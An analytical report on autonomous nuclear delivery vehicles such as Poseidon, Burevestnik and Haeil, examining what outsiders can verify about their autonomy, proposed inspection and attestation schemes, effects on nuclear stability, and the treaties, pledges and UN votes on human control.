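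Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and it would be unlikely to announce a new way of delivering them. It is a major drone manufacturer and can build large uncrewed aircraft such as the Heron TP, which has a wingspan of 26 metres, but this does not show that it has adapted one to carry a nuclear warhead. Outside analysts usually credit Israel with nuclear bombs for crewed aircraft, Jericho ballistic missiles and perhaps cruise missiles on submarines. The case is strongest for the aircraft and the Jericho, though even that rests on outside estimates.

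## What outsiders can verify about autonomy

Public evidence can often establish that a delivery vehicle exists, and sometimes that its owner intends it to carry a nuclear warhead. It seldom establishes what the vehicle does without human control, because that depends mainly on software. Photographs of Poseidon, satellite images of its submarine and radiation readings from its reactor do not reveal its code.

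People who want to restrict conventional autonomous weapons have the same problem. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, contrasts autonomy with uranium enrichment, which needs rows of centrifuges that inspectors can recognise. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely operated one, and its autonomy may be "just a setting". Inspecting the software would not give lasting assurance because, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*, an owner could pass an inspection and soon afterwards upload a version that attacks without an operator.

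Machine learning also makes autonomy harder to verify. Mittelsteadt (2021) notes in *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a learning system adjusts its own algorithms, sometimes until even good engineers cannot decipher them. This matters less for nuclear weapons if their software mostly follows rules that engineers wrote, as Horowitz and colleagues expect. An inspector could read such rules, but no nuclear-armed state is likely to hand them over.

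### What each kind of evidence can answer

| Evidence | Does it exist and work? | Is it meant to be nuclear? | What does it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | A claim that needs checking | Good, if the owner declares a nuclear role | A claim that outsiders can rarely check |
| Photographs and video | Good for existence, poor for performance | Occasionally, as with North Korea's warhead graphic | Visible sensors and antennas only |
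| Satellite images | Good for test sites, ships and submarines | Indirect, such as a nearby warhead store | Nothing |
| Radiation readings | Can reveal that a reactor ran or leaked | Nothing, at long range | Nothing |
| Budgets and contracts | Good for funding and delays | Sometimes | Sometimes, if they specify a crew or an uncrewed mode |
| Published intelligence | Often good for tests | Often good | Usually a label without reasons |
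| Technical papers and company announcements | What engineers are studying or selling | Rarely | What is possible, not what a weapon contains |
| Recovered wreckage | Good | Good, if the payload survives | Potentially good, if the computer survives |

Wreckage is the only evidence that could answer the third question directly, and it is rare. Ukraine obtained the remains of an Okhotnik in 2024 because the drone came down in Ukrainian-controlled territory. Russia sent ships to recover the remains of the Burevestnik that crashed in 2017. Few besides Russia and the US Navy could reach a Poseidon that failed in deep water.

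Hardware sets an upper limit on autonomy, because a vehicle cannot react to what it cannot detect. Naval News reasoned this way about AJX002 and its small sonar. But excellent sensors do not prove that a vehicle is highly autonomous, since it may use them only to stay on course. A smooth hull can also hide sensors from photographs.

### What a long underwater journey implies

Outsiders can also infer a minimum level of autonomy, because a vehicle that nobody can steer from a distance has to steer itself. This argument is fairly strong for Poseidon, but it establishes less than many press reports suggest.

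Start with the length of the journey. A knot is 1.852 kilometres an hour, so the 10,000 kilometres that Russia claims would take:

10,000 km ÷ (30 × 1.852 km/h) ≈ 180 hours at 30 knots

10,000 km ÷ (100 × 1.852 km/h) ≈ 54 hours at 100 knots

At the more plausible speeds of 54 to 70 knots, the journey would take three to just over four days. An operator steering the whole way would need a link that worked through seawater for that long.

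Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. The distance over which a signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength is called the skin depth. For most radio frequencies it is roughly 250/√*f* metres in seawater, where *f* is the frequency in hertz:

- Satellite navigation signals, at about 1.5 billion hertz, are beyond the range of this formula, but they fade within a centimetre or so.
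- Very low frequency signals, at 20,000 hertz, have a skin depth of about 1.8 metres. Submarines can receive them a little below the surface.
- Extremely low frequency signals, at 80 hertz, have a skin depth of about 28 metres. At a depth of 100 metres about 3 per cent of the signal strength remains, which a sensitive receiver can use. At 1,000 metres, the depth Russia claims for Poseidon, effectively nothing remains.

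The frequencies that get through also carry little information. A very low frequency station sends at most a few hundred bits a second, and an extremely low frequency one may need minutes to send a few characters. Live video needs about a million bits a second. The link is one-way, because an efficient transmitter at these frequencies needs an antenna hundreds of metres to many kilometres long. An operator would have to send instructions without any report from the vehicle on where it was or what was in front of it.

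The alternatives to radio are no better for continuous steering. Ordinary torpedoes can trail a guidance wire, but only for tens of kilometres rather than thousands. Sound travels much farther in water than radio does, but at 1.5 kilometres a second a message would take almost an hour to travel 5,000 kilometres. A vehicle could occasionally rise and put up an antenna so that an operator could correct its course, but this would expose it.

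Poseidon must navigate by itself and correct its own errors for most of a long journey. 38 North gives a drift of up to 1.85 kilometres a day for naval navigation systems. At the top rate, Poseidon would be about 4 kilometres off after 54 hours and 14 kilometres off after 180. An error of 14 kilometres is enough to miss a harbour entirely. To correct the drift, the vehicle would need to compare the seabed with a stored map or come up for a satellite signal.

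Correcting its own drift does not make Poseidon autonomous in the strict sense, since automated cruise missiles do that too. The argument does not imply that Poseidon picks its own target, and it does not settle the dispute over whether AI helps it evade defenders. It would also hold for a vehicle that followed a fixed course and did not respond to its surroundings.

The argument also does not rule out recalling the weapon. A recall order needs only one short, one-way message, whereas steering requires a continuous two-way stream of data. At 50 bits a second, a 100-bit coded order would take two seconds to arrive. Whether Poseidon could receive it depends on whether it carries a suitable receiver and how often it comes near enough to the surface, and there is no public information on either.

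The argument doesn't apply to aircraft and missiles, because radio works in air. Burevestnik could in principle exchange data with a satellite throughout a 15-hour flight. If it flies without an operator, its designers chose that, and outsiders would need evidence of the choice.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to deny

Governments usually have something to gain from how they describe a weapon's autonomy. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a state may automate its nuclear launch procedures, or only threaten to, because it expects the threat to give it leverage over an adversary. It can make the threat without working software. Similarly, if Russia persuades NATO that its Poseidon torpedo can find its way around any barrier, NATO has less reason to build barriers. Russia risks nothing by making the claim, because NATO cannot inspect the code.

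Governments also have reason to play down a weapon's autonomy, because allies, voters and other nuclear-armed states are likely to be more comfortable with a weapon under firm human control. A government can call its software intelligent at an arms exhibition and tell the United Nations that the same software is a tool for its operators, and both descriptions may be technically defensible.

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, shows how hard such claims are to resolve. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that one had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Kallenborn, Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could use the technology. Both statements suited a country that exports drones, since the denial answers critics and the acknowledgement may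 interest buyers. Three years later, Altmann still said only that early autonomous weapons may have been used in Libya. If outsiders can't settle the question for a conventional drone used in war, they are unlikely to settle it for a nuclear weapon that has only been tested.

A description of specific behaviour is more useful than an uncheckable adjective like "intelligent", because other people may be able to contradict it. North Korea said in 2023 that Haeil had followed ovals and figures of eight to a set point. If South Korean or American sonar operators were listening, they would know whether anything had taken such a course.

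### How SIPRI's survey handles thin evidence

Saalman wrote her SIPRI survey partly because few people had tried to map AI in nuclear forces country by country. It covers China, India and the United States, but not Russia or North Korea, whose weapons prompt most of the discussion.

The United States publishes a great deal about its nuclear command system, whereas China and India publish little. Saalman therefore relied on technical, media and industry reports, which are available for all three. This makes the countries easier to compare, but the people who produce these reports have reasons to overstate the use of AI. A contractor, for example, may call a product intelligent because that is what the customer wants to buy.

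Saalman chose the systems with "the strongest potential for AI integration" and acknowledges that "the exact nature of AI enablement is not always available". That is an understatement for the delivery vehicles, because she attributes possible AI functions to several of them without any detail about the software.

Her individual findings vary a great deal in strength, and her verbs are the best guide to which is which:

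- **Specific components and tests.** She names a Thales processor on India's Rafale fighters that handles airborne imagery up to 100 times faster than before, and an American drone that AI software has flown. A reader can go and check these.
- **Analogies.** Because the B-52H bomber appears to use AI in maintenance and planning, she thinks the B-2A "likely" does too. Because France has upgraded its own Mirage fighters with AI, she suggests that India's "may" have some.
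- **Possibilities.** She says AI pattern recognition "would" enhance the DF-26 missile's ability to hit moving ships. That is a statement about what would be useful. Her summary nevertheless lists the DF-26 among the Chinese systems that already have such functions.

An analogy between two aircraft is a reasonable guess when they share equipment and an owner, but it is much weaker when it depends on a chain of several links. For example, Saalman considers the X-62 test aircraft significant for nuclear forces partly because an earlier version helped test technology later used in the F-22, which she calls technically nuclear-capable. The F-22 has no known nuclear role, and even if it had one, a shared engineering history would not give the X-62 the same role.

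The survey's negative findings deserve as much attention. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident II, the missile that American and British submarines carry. She also notes that the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, has sophisticated navigation but does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

A more basic difficulty is that AI and autonomy are different. One of Saalman's examples for the B-52H is small drones that scan the bomber's surface for maintenance crews. The drones may use AI, but they don't make the bomber more autonomous. Conversely, a torpedo that used conventional programmed rules to steer around patrol ships would be more autonomous than any missile in the survey, but a search for AI could miss it.

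Saalman offers the survey as a starting point for talks on confidence-building. A finding qualified with "may" is enough for that purpose, because diplomats can ask about a system without knowing the answer. The finding becomes misleading when somebody repeats it without the "may". Similarly, the claim that AJX002 was nuclear became more definite as it passed from one outlet to another.

### Opening a weapon to inspectors

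Since outsiders can infer so little, states could try letting each other inspect their systems. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quoted by Altmann, considered arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are slightly less pessimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rating the verifiability of rules on such weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They think rules on computing in data centres could go from unverifiable to verifiable in the same five years.

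*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives a largely political explanation for the gap in verification, which is that transparency trades off against security. An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a weapon complies with a rule will probably also learn how to defeat the weapon, and the damage to security may outweigh the benefits of the whole agreement.

Nuclear arms control has sometimes avoided the trade-off with a narrow physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside but had different warhead arrangements. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without opening the missile, but no comparable instrument exists for software.

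Mittelsteadt proposes a narrower inspection. The owner would divide a weapon's electronics into closed "quarantine zones" and open "verification zones". Inspectors would assume that the closed zones might contain AI. They would examine only the subsystem that a person must control, such as the one that fires the weapon, and trace where its commands come from. If a command could come from a closed zone, the weapon would fail the inspection.

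Harack and colleagues discuss a similar hardware check, in which a neutral inspector confirms that the AI has no physical connection to the firing function. The inspector might have to check every weapon of that type, because one weapon's compliance doesn't show that the others comply.

Inspectors of a nuclear weapon would need to open the subsystem that arms and releases the warhead. This is among the equipment states guard most closely, because knowledge of its signals could help an enemy disable the weapon or a thief set it off. Inspectors also could trace only an earlier decision, such as the launch, to a person, because the final command to explode comes from the weapon's own electronics. The American human-in-the-loop commitment has the same problem.

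This kind of inspection would also not cover the navigation software. A torpedo could pass because a crew had armed it, even if software in a quarantine zone chose its route and perhaps its target.

### Logs, wrecks and tests

Altmann thinks that verification in advance is practically impossible and proposes checking after an attack. He and the American physicist Mark Gubrud first suggested the idea in 2013, in a working paper on compliance measures for ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Altmann's 2024 version works like this:

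1. The control station records what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave and who was responsible. The weapon records its own actions.
2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
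4. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It recomputes the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the records, then checks whether a person controlled the attack.

The scheme is clever and inexpensive, and it suits drones that attack often. It suits nuclear weapons badly because governments want to know about them before anybody uses one, and an audit several months after a nuclear attack would be of little help. Altmann recognises that a weapon that destroys itself must also transmit its record beforehand, but a deep-running torpedo can't do this. The scheme would be more useful for a reusable uncrewed bomber, which could return with its records after every patrol, though those records might reveal patrol routes and communication procedures.

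Kallenborn would examine the weapon itself for evidence. A wreck with no means of receiving commands probably operated alone. Flight logs may survive in its memory, and a reaction too quick for a person suggests that a computer made the decision. He also considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence against autonomy, but this is unreliable here because rule-based software runs on ordinary processors. Reaction speed is also of little help with a vehicle that takes days to arrive. Kallenborn warns that military vehicles may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

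Tests offer better opportunities, since states test nuclear delivery vehicles without nuclear explosions. Under the START treaties, Washington and Moscow exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Similar data from a Poseidon trial could reveal whether the vehicle changed course when a ship approached, but the owner could switch that function off during the trial. Telemetry would also expose speed, depth and noise-related behaviour, which a defender most wants to know.

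### Software attestation

More recently, researchers have tried to verify a computer's software through remote attestation. Protected hardware produces a cryptographic proof that the machine is running the expected program, which someone who cannot inspect the machine can check. Phones and cloud services already use the underlying hardware, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains.

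In principle, inspectors could approve a weapon's software once and later confirm that it had not changed. This would address Altmann's worry that different software could be uploaded quickly after an inspection. But someone would still have to read the approved code and work out what it would do in every situation it might encounter.

A program that is correct at start-up may also behave unexpectedly later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) reviews efforts to extend attestation to a program's behaviour while it runs, including in machines that control physical equipment. It also proposes comparing an AI agent's observed actions with the limits of its authorised job. That method is designed for computer clusters, where a monitor can watch continuously, which isn't possible with a torpedo that spends a week under the ocean.

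The hardware would also have to resist tampering by its owner, a government with its own laboratories and unlimited access to the chip. Commercial attestation serves cloud companies, which want to keep criminals out of their machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that it still falls well short of what an arms inspector would need, though the gap is narrowing.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether secure chips could enforce rules inside drones and other weapons. One unsolved problem is that a state might replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war begins. Another is proving that the chip controls the weapon without revealing the rest of the design. The paper notes that an arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could retaliate by ending its own cooperation.

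Attestation poses a third problem for nuclear forces because it requires the weapon to send a message. A missile submarine survives by staying silent, so its commander would not want a weapon aboard to report its condition to foreign inspectors. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a sensor that monitors the faint radiation from a weapon's electronics, but this would raise similar fears. The owner would have to trust that the foreign device was not also collecting other information or revealing the weapon's location.

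Cryptography may be more acceptable for verifying objects than behaviour. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to declare and track warheads with sealed digital records, as a supplement to ordinary inspections. The American physicist Richard Garwin proposed something similar for conventional forces in Europe in 1990. States could also deposit sealed records of weapon software, but resolving a dispute would eventually require opening the record and letting an inspector read the code.

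### Rules about what outsiders can see

The alternative to verifying software is to regulate physical features that inspectors can observe. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that states could regulate the size, weight or payload of AI-enabled weapons. Altmann says a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would have been the easiest to verify, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. He thinks it is too late for one, since about 40 countries already have armed drones.

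It may not be too late to limit the nuclear versions, because so few exist. A limit on uncrewed underwater vehicles above a certain diameter, or on submarines with tubes wide enough to launch them, would cover Poseidon whatever its software does. Satellites could monitor the shipyards, and inspectors could measure the tubes without examining the software. The rule would be crude, because it would also cover large conventional drones such as AJX002 and would miss a nuclear warhead in an ordinary-sized torpedo. For bombers, inspectors would have to look for nuclear wiring or a cockpit, but the B-21 has a cockpit whether or not it carries a crew.

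## Effects on nuclear stability, and the agreements that apply

Limits on autonomous nuclear weapons make sense only if the weapons make nuclear war more likely, and analysts disagree about whether they do. Horowitz and colleagues use the economist Thomas Schelling's test, under which the nuclear balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

### A surer second strike

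Russia says it needs Poseidon and Burevestnik because of American missile defences. Its leaders fear a combined attack, in which American precision weapons destroy most Russian missiles on the ground and interceptors stop the few that Russia fires back. Poseidon, a torpedo, would pass beneath the interceptors, however good they became. Hruby therefore describes Poseidon and Burevestnik as second-strike weapons. Like Perimeter, they might make Moscow less likely to fire on an uncertain warning, which would benefit the United States too.

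Horowitz and colleagues expect Poseidon to give Russia little reassurance. It could hit ports and coastal cities but not inland command bunkers or missile fields, which American defences might still protect. This objection depends on how much destruction Russia must threaten to deter an attack. If threatening a few large cities is enough, Poseidon could do that, since New York and Los Angeles are both on the coast.

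Russia hardly needs a new weapon to get past existing US missile defenses. When Putin announced Poseidon in 2018, the United States had 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and Russia had more than a thousand warheads on missiles that could reach American territory. Hruby adds that Sarmat should have enough range to approach from the south and avoid the interceptors in Alaska and California. Poseidon makes more sense as a hedge against a much larger defense system, such as the Golden Dome that Trump announced in 2025.

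A nuclear torpedo adds more to a state's deterrent when its enemy's main targets are near the sea. South Korea and Japan fit that description, since Busan, Tokyo and Osaka are all ports. Haeil might be more useful to North Korea than Poseidon is to Russia, if it works and can travel far enough.

Two states that feel safe from all-out nuclear war may also take more risks in smaller conflicts, which political scientists call the stability-instability paradox. Horowitz and colleagues think Poseidon's largest effect might be at sea, where Russia could use it to destroy a carrier group without hitting a city. The threat might make NATO more cautious, or NATO might promise to respond in kind, which would make a nuclear exchange more likely. The argument assumes that Poseidon can find a moving carrier group, which Russia has not shown.

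### More time in the air

Uncrewed bombers might also help stability by staying in the air for long periods. An attacker can destroy bombers on a runway but would struggle to find them all in flight, so a government with bombers already in the air is under less pressure to act quickly. It can move them closer to an adversary to show that it is serious, and call them back if the crisis eases. Horowitz and colleagues think uncrewed aircraft could stay up for several days with refuelling, until they ran short of engine lubricant or a part failed.

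Crewed bombers can also keep nuclear weapons in the air continuously if an air force has enough of them to take turns. The United States kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air for much of the 1960s. One collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. In both accidents, the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The United States ended the patrols after the Thule crash.

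An uncrewed fleet would need fewer aircraft to keep the same number in the air. But it would bring back the danger that ended the earlier patrols, with nobody aboard to handle an emergency. A poorer state might want drones as a cheap substitute for bombers, though Horowitz and colleagues expect cheaper aircraft to be less likely to survive.

### Losing control of a weapon

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, describes an "always-never dilemma" in which a nuclear force must always be ready to fire when its government orders it to, and must never fire otherwise. Sagan considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both. Removing the crew makes it harder to guarantee that a weapon is never fired without an order.

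A malfunction could send an uncrewed bomber into another country's airspace during a crisis, where the other side might mistake it for an attack. A hacker could also send one there deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues describe a worst case, which they consider less likely: a third party takes over one state's vehicle and uses it to attack another state. The two states could then go to war even though neither government ordered the strike.

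A radio link would let a government recall its weapon but would also give an enemy a way to interfere. Designers can reduce the risk of hacking, but not eliminate it, by encrypting the link and limiting it to a few simple commands.

How much the lack of a recall matters depends on the length of the journey. Horowitz and colleagues calculated Poseidon's travel time to New York at 70 knots:

- From the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, it would take about 41 hours.
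- From Bear Island, at the edge of the Barents Sea, it would take about 57 hours.
- From near Bermuda, it would take about 10.5 hours.

Launching Poseidon from near Bermuda would reduce the risk that a ceasefire came too late to stop the torpedo, but would bring the submarine close to American coastal defences. The risk of a late ceasefire would matter less if Russia used Poseidon only after suffering a nuclear attack, since there might be little left to negotiate.

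These delays come more from Poseidon's slow journey than from its software. A weapon that chose its own target could also hit the wrong one and perhaps bring a third country into the war, but no public evidence shows that any of these weapons can choose its own target.

### Launches an adversary cannot read

Satellites detect the heat of a ballistic missile within about a minute of launch, and radars can then estimate where it will land. The country under attack has very little time to respond, but it knows what is happening. The departure of a vehicle that can wait for orders is harder to interpret, because it could mean an attack, a patrol, an exercise or a warning.

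An adversary could mistake a patrol for an attack and strike first, or mistake an attack for a patrol and do nothing. Large conventional drones add to the confusion, because an observer who sees something like AJX002 leaving harbour cannot tell what is inside it. Existing arrangements don't help much. Washington and Moscow notify each other of ballistic missile launches in advance under a 1988 agreement, but the agreement doesn't cover torpedoes or cruise missiles.

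Ambiguity alone isn't a convincing objection, however. Missile submarines have patrolled in secret since 1960 and their departures reveal little about their orders, yet most analysts consider them stabilising because an attacker can't find them. A Poseidon waiting in the ocean would be hidden in much the same way. The important difference is that it would have no crew to question a strange order, report a fault or bring the weapon home.

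Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, then co-chairs of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, concluded in their foreword to Hruby's review that the new Russian systems would probably increase instability, because the weapons were unlikely to persuade the United States to drop its own nuclear plans. Their view has since gained some support, as the American sea-launched cruise missile has survived an attempt to cancel it. But Congress had other reasons for keeping that missile, so its survival is weak evidence that Poseidon started an arms race.

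### Whether fear leads to riskier autonomy

Horowitz and colleagues predict that the more a state fears losing its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept from autonomy. That fear may exceed the danger. For example, they doubt some analysts' forecast that networks of sea and air drones will make missile submarines easy to find. They argue that small drones have short-range sensors and poor communications, and that an attacker would have to find and destroy a whole fleet almost at once. A government that believed the forecast might still raise its alert level or let junior officers order a launch.

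**Russia** partly fits the prediction. It fears American missile defences and is building two weapons that the United States considers too risky or unnecessary to copy. But the risks it has clearly accepted, flying a reactor and leaving a warhead unattended for days, do not require much autonomy, and Russia has not shown that either weapon does more than follow a planned route. Perimeter fits the prediction better because it automated part of the launch process and its designers were worried about a surprise attack.

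**North Korea** has more reason to be afraid, with perhaps 50 warheads and a much stronger enemy. If the prediction is right, its Haeil drone should be highly autonomous, but North Korea has described only a drone that follows a set pattern. It seems more willing to automate the order to launch. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system, though this may mean that officers have orders to fire rather than that a computer does it.

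**The United States** is confident of its second strike and plans to fly the B-21 with a crew, which fits the prediction. But the Air Force also had doubts about the cost and usefulness of large uncrewed aircraft. Project Brass Ring fits the prediction less well, because it was meant to protect crews and began in 1949, when no other country could threaten American nuclear forces.

China also complicates the prediction. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which warned that AI could weaken deterrence merely by making retaliation less credible. Chinese experts have worried about this for years, but the weapons China has shown publicly are mostly more and better missiles. A state that fears for its deterrent can build more of the weapons it already has, if it has enough money.

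Fear seems to explain why states build unusual delivery vehicles better than it explains how autonomous they make them. Four countries are too few to establish a rule, and so little is public about the software that outside observers might not be able to tell a highly autonomous Poseidon from one with little autonomy.

### Threats backed by an automated launch

A state might also automate its nuclear forces to intimidate other states. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether a nuclear threat is more persuasive when a computer would carry it out. Their study concerns automated launch, not autonomous delivery systems.

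The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might gain a similar advantage, because the machine would follow its instructions whatever the consequences.

Participants in the experiments read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All of them first read that Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. They then read an explicit nuclear threat, in which either people would control the launch or Russia's AI would automatically launch at least one nuclear weapon if its sensors detected a NATO attack.

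Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and on members of the British parliament (MPs). The second public sample and the MPs read milder wording, which no longer said that a computer would make the final decision in place of Putin. Each MP saw both explicit threats, in random order.

The table gives the effect of automation, comparing the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control:

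| Participants | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Expected chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

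Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first sample, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The type of threat affected the MPs less. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under human control and 39.1 per cent after the automated threat.

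Automation made MPs less willing to defy Russia, even though it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation. It included only 117 MPs, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

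The scenario also removed the main practical obstacle to such a threat by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In reality, outsiders would have great difficulty confirming what the software did. A government gains nothing from the threat if it keeps the system secret, and it may not be believed if it announces it.

These results don't apply to Poseidon or Haeil. An automated launch threat works, if it works at all, because the other side can avoid the attack by giving in. Once a torpedo that nobody can recall has been launched, giving in no longer prevents the attack. A vehicle that waited for orders would be more useful for making threats, but the experiments did not include one.

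### What New START counted

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, was the last agreement that limited their long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted three kinds of weapon:

- land-based ballistic missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres
- submarine-launched ballistic missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres
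- heavy bombers, which qualified if they could fly more than 8,000 kilometres or carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles

New START's limits did not cover Poseidon, because it is not a missile, or Burevestnik, because it is not ballistic. Burevestnik also fell outside the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched cruise missiles only up to a range of 5,500 kilometres. No country had one with a longer range when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated that treaty. An uncrewed B-21 would probably have counted under New START, because the treaty's definition of a heavy bomber did not mention a crew.

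Under Article V of New START, if one side believed that a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, it could raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission. The clause did not require the two sides to agree, and it did not stop the other side from deploying the weapon while they talked.

American officials argued in 2019 that Poseidon and Burevestnik were new kinds of strategic arms that the two sides should discuss under New START. Russia accepted that the treaty covered Sarmat and the Avangard glide vehicle, which both use ballistic missiles, but said that including the other two would require an amendment. Russia had the better case that the treaty's limits did not apply to them, since the treaty defined its categories precisely. But an intercontinental nuclear torpedo is hard to describe as anything but a new kind of strategic arm, so the United States had the better case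 on consultation. The dispute had no practical effect because neither weapon had entered service when the treaty ended.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which had already been used, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump said he preferred to negotiate a new and better treaty. Later in February, Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

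That restraint is voluntary, and it would not affect Poseidon or Burevestnik even if both sides kept to it, because neither weapon ever counted toward the limits. To cover them, a new treaty would have to name them or define its categories more broadly, for example by including any uncrewed vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,500 kilometres.

### The Seabed Treaty and a waiting torpedo

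Russia and the United States are both parties to the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which remains in force. It forbids them to place nuclear weapons, or structures built to store, test or launch such weapons, on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from a coast. A state may still place them within 12 nautical miles of its own coast.

The Seabed Treaty does not restrict weapons moving through the water, so it does not cover a Poseidon launched from a submarine, or Haeil as North Korea has described it. Placing Skif, the reported seabed version of Poseidon, in a container on the floor of the open ocean would be almost exactly what the treaty forbids, although the same container would be legal within 12 miles of Russia's Arctic coast.

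It is harder to say whether the treaty bans a Poseidon that settles on the seabed without a container. When the United States ratified the treaty, it took the view that submarines could rest on the bottom, because a vessel that can navigate in the water above is like any other ship. Russia could argue the same for Poseidon. But unlike a submarine, Poseidon is itself the weapon, and leaving one on the seabed for months looks very much like placing it there. If it hovered just above the bottom, the treaty would probably not apply.

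Enforcement is weak. Parties may observe each other's activities on the seabed and ask questions, but someone would have to find the container before anyone could challenge it. Parties can also take a dispute to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. These promises are political, so breaking one would not violate a treaty. Their wording also differs in ways that matter for uncrewed vehicles.

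In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. US national policy from the same year uses nearly the same words.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time China had endorsed the principle for nuclear weapons specifically. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to more general language. According to Saalman, it says that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control but doesn't specify which systems are relevant.

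China's change may mean that it is backing away from the nuclear promise, or just that it is using its standard language about military AI, which dates from 2021. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because the white paper did not withdraw the 2024 statement.

At a UN debate on 19 October 2026, India's representative said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

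Russia appears to have made no comparable pledge about AI. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as the states with commitments to limit automation in nuclear command, but not Russia. Russia's published nuclear doctrine assigns the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but it doesn't rule out a system like Perimeter acting on authority the president has given in advance.

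### Votes at the United Nations

In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over the systems that command, control and communicate with nuclear weapons. Of the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan did not.

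The vote doesn't reliably show what these governments think about human control, since three of the opponents had already promised it. Nuclear-armed states often resist resolutions on how they should manage their arsenals, whatever they think of the particular demand. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

Russia's record on military AI is more consistent. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea opposed a broader text on the subject, which won 165 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly adopted a follow-up in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, and the United States joined the opponents.

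In November 2026 Russia won a vote in the Assembly's economic committee on its own AI resolution, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that the text expressly excludes military uses. Russia is therefore willing to sponsor international principles on AI, but has excluded weapons from them.

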